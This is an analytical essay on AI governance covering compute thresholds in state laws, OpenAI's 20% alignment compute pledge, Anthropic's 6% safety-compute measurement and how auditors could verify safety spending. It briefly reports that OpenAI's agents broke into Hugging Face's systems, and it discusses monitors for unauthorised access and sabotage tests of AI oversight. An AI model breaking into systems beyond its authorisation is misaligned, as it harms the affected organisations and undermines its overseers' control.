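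Newsom signed SB 53 with the same 10²⁶-operation threshold as SB 1047, so compute thresholds as such can't have been his decisive objection to the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a crude threshold is easier to accept when it triggers lighter duties. The legislature also conceded part of his point by stating in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

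### Regulating the developer by its research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. The trigger would be a company's total spending on AI research and development, with about $1 billion a year as a possible threshold. Part of their reasoning is that frontier development can create risks through weak security or unreleased systems used internally, as well as through a finished model. A company-wide trigger also removes the incentive to keep each training run just under a threshold.

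This rule fits the spending evidence better than one that counts only the final training run. OpenAI's research compute alone cost several times the limit in 2024, so the rule would have covered the company whether or not it released GPT-4.5. MiniMax and Z.ai would probably have been far below the limit.

DeepSeek would probably have fallen below the spending threshold too, since SemiAnalysis estimates its costs at only about $0.6 billion a year, even with High-Flyer's share included. Regulation by spending would therefore have missed V3, just as the compute limits do. A spending threshold is a good way to identify organisations with the means to push the frontier forward, but it can miss those that are able to follow them cheaply.

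Research spending would also need a careful definition, because Meta's research budget covers much besides large AI models and OpenAI's 2024 accounts appear to spread some research compute over several years. Still, auditors already check research spending, whereas a training compute figure usually comes from the developer alone. California's yearly review has to consider whether outsiders can verify each definition, and both spending and revenue are easier to verify than FLOP.

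The state laws already mix the two approaches. A single model is enough to bring a company under the law, and the company's revenue then determines how heavy its duties are. Those duties include regular reports on the risks of using models internally.

### What cloud providers could report

Cloud companies' records could help check a developer's compute total. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Biden's executive order had provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

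SB 1047 contained a state version that also applied to domestic customers. The operator of a cluster of that size would have had to record the identity, means of payment and business purpose of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train one, log the customer's IP addresses and access times, and keep the records for seven years.

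A cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second needs about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision, and would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 33 days at 35% utilisation. The definition would miss some smaller clusters that can do the same run more slowly. Epoch AI's low estimate is that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 H100s. That many chips fall short of 10²⁰ operations a second even at their faster 8-bit speed, but could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under three months.

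Such records would identify who was using rented chips, which satellite images and owners' accounts can't do. Together with bills for chip-hours, they would also show the most compute a customer could have used for training at that provider. They wouldn't reliably distinguish a final training run from experiments or from serving customers, and a developer could divide its work among several providers. The federal proposal also left out some foreign providers. The White House alleges that Moonshot AI used Blackwell chips in Thailand. If it did, the records would have revealed this to an American agency only if the provider was American or resold an American company's service.

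President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on model training. A 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers remained, but the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule under either order.

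## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to alignment

None of these laws requires a developer to spend any compute on safety, but OpenAI voluntarily promised to do so in July 2023. People familiar with the work later told journalists that the team set up to lead it had received only a small fraction of the promised compute, while OpenAI said in 2024 that it was still keeping its promise. Both accounts could be right, because the wording of the promise was vague.

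### The announcement

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve alignment within four years for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

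The plan needed a lot of compute because OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on a very large scale. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to judge a model's behaviour, which won't work reliably once the model is much smarter than they are. To check that the automated researcher was aligned, OpenAI planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and to train misaligned models deliberately to see whether its tests would detect them. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

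The announcement was fairly clear about what the compute was for, but less clear about which teams would get it. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet and expected many other teams to contribute. It also said this work was in addition to existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The natural reading is that the compute was for aligning superintelligence, whichever team did the work, and that ordinary product safety didn't count toward the pledge.

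### Refused requests for chips

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) cited about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They were therefore comparing the team's compute with the amount pledged, not with 20% of the larger fleet OpenAI had by 2024.

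OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. According to Kahn's sources, the team's regular budget was far below the promised level, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

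The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and staff forced his return. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

Only Leike complained under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. This supports the claim of a shortage, but he gave no percentage. The reports of refused requests and the comparison with 20% come from unnamed sources, who told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs or shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, but the parts that Kahn quotes are about testing models, not compute.

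### A broader description of the pledge

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, what steps it was taking to do so, and, if it would not, what the actual percentage would be (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The letter left out the pledge's words "secured to date", which made the promised amount larger. It also asked about AI safety in general, which made the commitment easier for OpenAI to meet.

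OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In his letter, Kwon wrote that the pledge was for safety work throughout the company and was never meant for a single team, but he gave no figure for the compute used so far. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI had committed the compute to "safety efforts across the entire company". NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reproduces the post.

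OpenAI was right that it had never promised all the compute to one team. But "safety efforts" can include testing a new version of ChatGPT or blocking harmful requests, which the 2023 announcement had treated as separate work. Under the broader description, OpenAI could count compute it would have used anyway.

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. Tech Brew says the investigation drew on Sutskever's memos and on notes that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, took while he worked at OpenAI, but it doesn't say where the percentage came from. Amodei's notes can't be the source, because he left years before the pledge. The figure is consistent with Kahn's account, although the two reports may share sources. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety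 projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but that doesn't show how much compute the team had received.

There is good evidence that the Superalignment team got far less than 20%. Several people gave consistent accounts, Leike's complaint supports them, and OpenAI could have answered with a number but didn't. The evidence that OpenAI broke the literal pledge is much weaker, because nobody outside the company knows how much compute other teams used for alignment, and the pledge's four-year period doesn't end until July 2027.

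### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20%. The pledge might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of the pledged compute in the fourth.

The differences are large because OpenAI's fleet of chips was growing so fast. Suppose that the whole fleet triples every year, which is about as fast as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's compute spending has grown. If OpenAI reserves a fifth of its 2023 fleet and never adds to it, the reserve's share of the total in year n is:

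share = 20% ÷ 3^(n − 1)

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the whole fleet as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, used every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5% of the 2023 fleet, used every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Nothing for three years, then as much as the second reading gives in total | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

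The most generous reading requires 40 times as much compute as the least generous one. The phrase "secured to date" seems to rule out the first row, although many people understood the pledge that way. The second row fits the wording well, and under it OpenAI could keep its promise while devoting less than 1% of its current compute to alignment. Under the last row, it could devote no compute to the pledge until July 2026 and still meet it in full with 3% of its compute over the following year.

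OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024, a fifth of which is $1.4 billion. If its 2023 fleet cost a third as much to run, a fifth of that fleet would have cost about $470 million a year.

Growth in OpenAI's total compute doesn't explain the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2%, though. The team existed for only ten months, and over that time the reserved compute would have shrunk from 20% to about 8% of the total. Even under the 5% reading, the share would have fallen from 5% to about 2%. The New Yorker's figure is compatible with the pledge only if OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute later, or if other teams were already using a lot of it for alignment.

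The word "secured" is ambiguous too. OpenAI rented nearly all its chips, so "secured" could mean the capacity it was already using or all the capacity it had under contract. The second reading could make the pledge more demanding. If OpenAI had twice as much capacity under contract as it had running in July 2023, a fifth of the contracted capacity would have equaled 40% of the running capacity.

The type of chip the team received also matters. Nvidia's H100 is about three times as fast as the older A100. In a fleet with equal numbers of each, a team with 20% of the chips, all A100s, would have only 10% of the computing power. By the same arithmetic, the New Yorker's 2% would be 1% if it is a share of chips rather than of computing power. Older chips may also have too little memory for experiments on the largest models, so even an accurate figure for a team's share of computing power can overstate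 what the team can do.

### What a checkable pledge would specify

An outsider could check a pledge like this only if it specified the pool of compute, the period, the kind of work that counts and who does the checking. For example, a company could pledge that in every quarter of 2027, at least 10% of the chip-hours on all hardware it owns or rents, converted to H100 equivalents, will go to the research projects on a public list. A named auditor would publish the result, based on records from the software that assigns jobs to chips.

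Each part closes a gap in the 2023 wording. A share of all chip-hours grows as the company adds chips, the quarterly minimum prevents it from leaving all the promised computing to the last year, and the conversion to H100 equivalents prevents it from meeting the target with old hardware. The public list is needed because much work serves both safety and product development. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

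The company should also measure its pledge by the compute that safety teams use, and specify who can refuse their requests. Otherwise it could reserve chips for safety and then lend them to another team whenever a release is late. But a safety team with a usage target might run wasteful experiments to reach it. Publishing both the compute that teams requested and the compute they used would make either problem easier to spot.

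A company has some good reasons to avoid such a precise promise. Alignment research may need few chips in one quarter and many in the next, and a detailed breakdown would reveal some of the company's plans to competitors. An annual minimum and a confidential audit with a published total would mostly solve these two problems.

### OpenAI's later commitments

OpenAI has made larger financial commitments since 2023, but they cover much more than alignment. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 without a time frame. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The grants are for health research and for dealing with AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, among other things. OpenAI lists technical safety among the purposes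 of the $25 billion but hasn't given it a fixed share. The $1 billion pledge sets an amount and a deadline, so outsiders can eventually compare it with the grants made, but that won't show how much the company spends on alignment.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. The grant is much smaller than the compute pledge but easier to check, because the amount, recipient and administrator are all public. OpenAI has no influence over which projects the fund supports, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. At $2 per chip-hour, the grant would rent about 430 chips for a year. It can't replace compute inside the company, since OpenAI says independent researchers often struggle to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of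 compute.

A separate 20% figure appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. The monitors use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they cover. If monitored inference made up a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would use the equivalent of 5% of the total. The true proportion isn't public, but it has probably risen, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings.

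This is better evidence of safety effort than the 2023 pledge, because it describes the cost of work that OpenAI says it is already doing. But monitoring today's models isn't research into aligning superintelligence, so it wouldn't count towards the pledge as announced, though it would under Altman's 2024 description. OpenAI could therefore move closer to 20% by running and monitoring more agents, without doing any more alignment research.

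OpenAI has also published a measure of staff time. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. New hires and researchers moving from other work both contributed. The growth suggests a real shift of effort, particularly because it sped up after the July attack. However, OpenAI's summary doesn't give safety and alignment's share of all research work, and more researchers don't necessarily get more chips. Kahn's sources described a team with enough people but too little compute.

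In the summer of 2026 OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks, and it later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions delayed the company's work and probably reduced its revenue, and they are stronger evidence of safety effort than a promise to spend compute later.

None of these commitments and disclosures meets the conditions for a checkable compute pledge, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure comparable to the 6% that Anthropic has measured for itself. Of the missing parts, an outside check looks easiest to supply. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The stated aims don't include auditing the compute budget, but OpenAI could add that before the four years end in July 2027. The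 assessors would first need to know what OpenAI counts as the compute it had secured in July 2023.

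## Anthropic's 6%: measuring how much compute goes to safety

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. OpenAI hasn't published a measured safety share. Anthropic's figure is useful mainly because there are so few others like it. Anthropic measured it over a short period and by its own definition, and a lot of safety effort needs hardly any compute.

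### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published the 6% figure on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after its chief executive called for slower frontier development. The post also covers how much of the company's research Claude does and how Anthropic oversees its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own.

The compute measurement covers 13 to 20 July. Safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and calls its figures conservative for this reason.

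Anthropic's rule for counting mixed work could make a large difference to the safety share. Suppose 6% of research compute goes to safety work and another 10% to work that serves safety and capability equally, such as training a model to follow instructions. Anthropic's rule would count none of the mixed work as safety, giving a share of 6%. Splitting the mixed work evenly would give 11%, and counting all of it as safety would give 16%.

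The figure may be less conservative in another way, because it counts evaluations as safety work and a developer needs some of them anyway to find out whether a model is fit to sell. If the category includes routine pre-release tests, part of the 6% is ordinary product development.

### What the 12% means

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. Soni, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all treat it as the share of compute for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI carries out, that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg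 report, combines the two figures into a range of 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring". That label is too narrow, since the category includes alignment and interpretability research.

The first reading is by far the most likely. Reuters and Infobae published it within about a day of Anthropic's post, whereas the EconoTimes article appeared five weeks later and seems to be the only source for its interpretation.

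If the first reading is right, AI-driven work makes up twice as large a share of safety compute as of all research compute. AI-driven work also can't have used more than about half of all research compute, because 12% of half is 6% of the total, which is all the compute that went to safety. Safety researchers may rely on agents more than their colleagues do, or the difference may come from the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work and which people may still direct.

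### What one week can show

A single large training run can use much of a developer's computing capacity for months, so the safety share should fall when one starts and rise when it ends. If capability work had halved that week and safety work had stayed the same, Anthropic would have reported 11% instead of 6%. The company expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, so outsiders would need the amount of safety compute as well as the share to tell whether safety work had changed.

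The 6% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Anthropic's figure is a share of the compute it currently uses for research, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

### A rough price for the 6%

Anthropic's accounts imply that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Applying the safety share to that amount gives:

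6% × $5.93 billion ≈ $360 million

This estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that the July week was typical of January to June, although it fell just after that period. The second is that safety work costs as much per unit of compute as other research, which would be wrong if safety teams got older chips. The third, that the $5.93 billion covers the same activities as Anthropic's research pool, is doubtful. If a fifth of the money paid for lawyers, salespeople and other staff to use Claude, the estimate would drop to about $285 million. The true amount could also be higher, because the $5.93 billion is a minimum.

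According to The Indian Express's summary of Reuters' review, Anthropic didn't disclose its spending on safety research in the September draft of its prospectus, and it described the returns on its safety investments as unclear. The company also warned investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

Money looks like the least serious of those three constraints, since $360 million is less than 0.3% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of June. Compute is scarcer, and any chip Anthropic gives to a safety team is one it could have used to earn revenue or train a better model.

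### A safety result for $18,000

Compute is an input to research, and some useful safety research needs very little of it. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied much the same question in 2023.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains how the researchers scored the work. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The result is the part of the distance between them that a method recovers:

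gap recovered = (score reached − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A method that recovers 100% makes the strong model as good as if it had learned from correct answers, even though its supervisor makes mistakes. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Nine agents worked in parallel, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so each averaged about 89 hours. They proposed their own hypotheses, designed experiments and shared their findings with each other.

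The estimated $360 million would pay for 20,000 experiments at that price. A developer could therefore produce many more such results without visibly changing the share of its compute that goes to safety, or raise that share considerably with one expensive test that found nothing.

But 97% overstates what Anthropic got for its $18,000. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells, which are the ones that matter for safety. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is much of the difficulty in most safety research. The $18,000 presumably leaves out their salaries and the cost of training Claude.

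Compute spending is still some evidence of safety effort. Because results from small models transfer poorly to large ones, someone has to test safety methods on large models too, which takes far more chips. A very low safety share could mean that a developer tests its methods only on small models.

Where more compute does help, the returns are likely to diminish. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for progress in AI software:

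progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If the same equation held for safety research, doubling the safety share from 6% to 12% with the same staff would speed up safety research by about 37%. Capability research's share would fall from 94% to 88%, slowing it by only about 3%. Nobody has tested the equation on safety research, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but they suggest that a developer with a small safety share could raise it without slowing its other research much.

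### Effort that needs few chips

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged safety research often needs less compute than frontier training, so the compute share doesn't directly represent its overall effort. The share most obviously leaves out researchers' pay. It also leaves out security, since protecting a model's parameters from theft takes engineers and restrictions on staff access more than it takes chips. Outside testing takes a developer's staff time and causes some delay.

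Automated oversight may also include human review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review the 50 or so most urgent. Those reviews may be the most important part of the process, but they use almost no compute.

A developer can also give something up for safety in ways that wouldn't raise the share of its compute spent on safety. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* goes through a list of such decisions that Dario Amodei gave in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record. The list includes delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

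Pausing training can cost even more than safety compute. The cost of OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 isn't public, but Anthropic's compute bills, about $760 million a week in the third quarter, indicate the scale. If two thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, leaving those chips idle for two weeks would waste about $1 billion, nearly three times the estimate for half a year of safety compute. The real cost would probably be lower, because a developer short of capacity could use the chips to serve customers.

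### Whether bigger spenders do more for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of outside experts grades developers. The December 2025 edition matches the spending figures reasonably well, since most of them are for 2025.

| Developer | Annual spending | Safety grade, December 2025 |
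|---|---|---|
| Meta | $72.2 billion | D |
| OpenAI | $17.2 billion | C+ |
| xAI | About $8.5 billion | D |
| Anthropic | $7.3 billion | C+ |
| DeepSeek | About $0.6 billion | D |

The spending figures measure different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Even so, there is no sign that the biggest spenders get the best grades. Meta spent more than a hundred times as much as DeepSeek, and both got the same grade. Z.ai also got that grade, and its research compute cost only $216 million in the year to June 2025.

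Measuring compute in chips instead of money gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet its letter grade was no better than Anthropic's.

The index is a weak measure of safety effort, though. The graders rely largely on what companies publish or choose to tell them, so a developer that does good work without publicising it will score badly, and thorough reports may earn a developer a better grade than its practices deserve. A single grade also averages different things, such as a company's treatment of whistleblowers and its plans for controlling superintelligence. The organisation that produces the index has campaigned for a pause, and may choose criteria that a developer opposed to one would reject. These problems could explain a difference of one grade, so the index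 is more useful for identifying companies that disclose very little than for ranking the rest.

### Do greater means lead to greater effort?

If Anthropic kept devoting the same share of its compute spending to safety as in the first half of the year, it would spend about $390 million on safety compute in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase would come only from higher prices for short-notice capacity, but the amount of safety work should still grow with the company.

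Developers also argue that safety research is most useful on the best models, which only rich companies can build. Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin holds against it. The argument has some force, because methods that work on small models may fail on large ones, as the April experiment showed. But it justifies almost any amount of spending on capability, since a developer can always say it must stay ahead first.

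The case against starts with Anthropic's spending commitments. Anthropic must pay for most of its future computing capacity whether or not it needs it, and it said in its draft prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was necessary to stay competitive. Those obligations give it less freedom to delay a release. Calvin's complaints include both the compute deals and Anthropic's decision to drop a commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that risks were under control. The two happened during the same period of growth, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

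Anthropic's ownership and legal structure could weaken this pressure. The Indian Express reports that the company's seven co-founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on certain key matters after the share sale, and that its legal form lets its leaders weigh public benefit against profit. These arrangements protect safety spending from impatient shareholders only if the founders want to protect it.

More resources probably increase the amount of safety work a developer does. It is unknown whether they also increase safety's share of compute, because Anthropic's 6% covers one week and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The share matters more if risk grows with capability, since safety research then has to keep up with the rest of the company's work. OpenAI's experience isn't encouraging, because managers reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips while the company's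 fleet was growing quickly.

### Measures beyond a compute share

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. The lead author works at GovAI, which studies AI governance. Several of the measures would help to provide information that a compute share leaves out, though the paper isn't mainly about safety budgets.

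| Measure | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in each team | How many people work on safety | Also changes with funding and the job market |
| Researchers' time by activity | Time spent checking AI's work | Time is a poor guide to quality, and tracking raises privacy concerns |
| Compute by activity | How much goes to training, evaluation and internal use of AI | Companies may classify the same work differently |
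| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether people or machines do most of the work | Also changes with chip prices |
| Tests with an AI told to sabotage research | How often the company's oversight catches it | Test conditions may be unrealistic |
| Defects in AI-produced work | How many errors get past reviewers | Some errors stay hidden |

The last two come closest to measuring results. A developer that caught 95% of sabotage attempts with a small budget would be doing better than one that caught 60% with a large one, provided the tests were equally hard.

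The compute measure that Chan and colleagues describe would not show what share of compute goes to safety, because it sorts compute by stage of development, such as pre-training or evaluation. Anthropic's division into safety and capability is more informative for this purpose, but it requires many more judgements about what a piece of work is for.

Chan and colleagues rate data on compute use as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and productivity to its rivals. They suggest that governments could collect it confidentially, possibly publishing only industry totals. That would protect trade secrets, but it would hide which developer spends the least on safety. Headcounts are easier to get, and outsiders can already estimate some of them from sites such as LinkedIn.

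As agents take over more safety research, developers will use compute for work they used to pay people to do, which may change how useful a compute share is as evidence. The safety share could rise with no increase in safety effort, although it would also reflect more of the total effort.

### What embedded evaluators could verify

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like the 6%.

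An evaluator could check the 6% without examining every job by drawing 1,000 at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute, and classifying them independently. The resulting estimate would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true share, which is close enough to tell 6% from 3% but not from 7%. Repeating this sampling in other weeks would show whether July was typical.

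Deciding what counts as safety work is harder. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to log all their compute and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, that an outside auditor would verify. They would count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which presumably still lets work that is mostly about safety count as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capability than too little.

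Their strictness makes sense for limiting the compute that goes to capability, where the main danger is that a developer disguises capability research as safety. Someone measuring safety effort also has to worry about counting safety work as capability research, because much practical safety work also makes a model more useful. The best disclosure would report mixed work as a separate category and let readers decide how to count it.

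Dean and Larsen also propose that developers describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each uses. If a tenth of that compute were actually going to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one capability project about 96% of the time, though an evaluator would still have to recognise it from the description.

A determined developer could defeat simple checks, for example by using computing capacity it leaves out of the log. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If they mean 6% of all compute, an audit could confirm a large cut in capability research, but the error would exceed the 4% that goes to other research in their example. Such an audit couldn't confirm a small safety share at a company trying to deceive the auditors.

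Evaluators can also improve how a company collects its evidence. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence on automated research in its February 2026 risk report. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options for the staff surveys behind that evidence.

Access doesn't end disagreement about what the evidence means. After working inside Anthropic, METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half once the growth in research compute is properly accounted for. Publishing compute by activity for several years would help outsiders judge that dispute and would show whether safety kept its share as the total grew.

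The most valuable records for judging safety effort may be those that show how managers respond to safety teams, rather than those that track chips. An evaluator with internal access could read the teams' requests for compute and staff and see which ones managers refused. They could also check whether a warning from those teams had ever delayed a release, and for how long.
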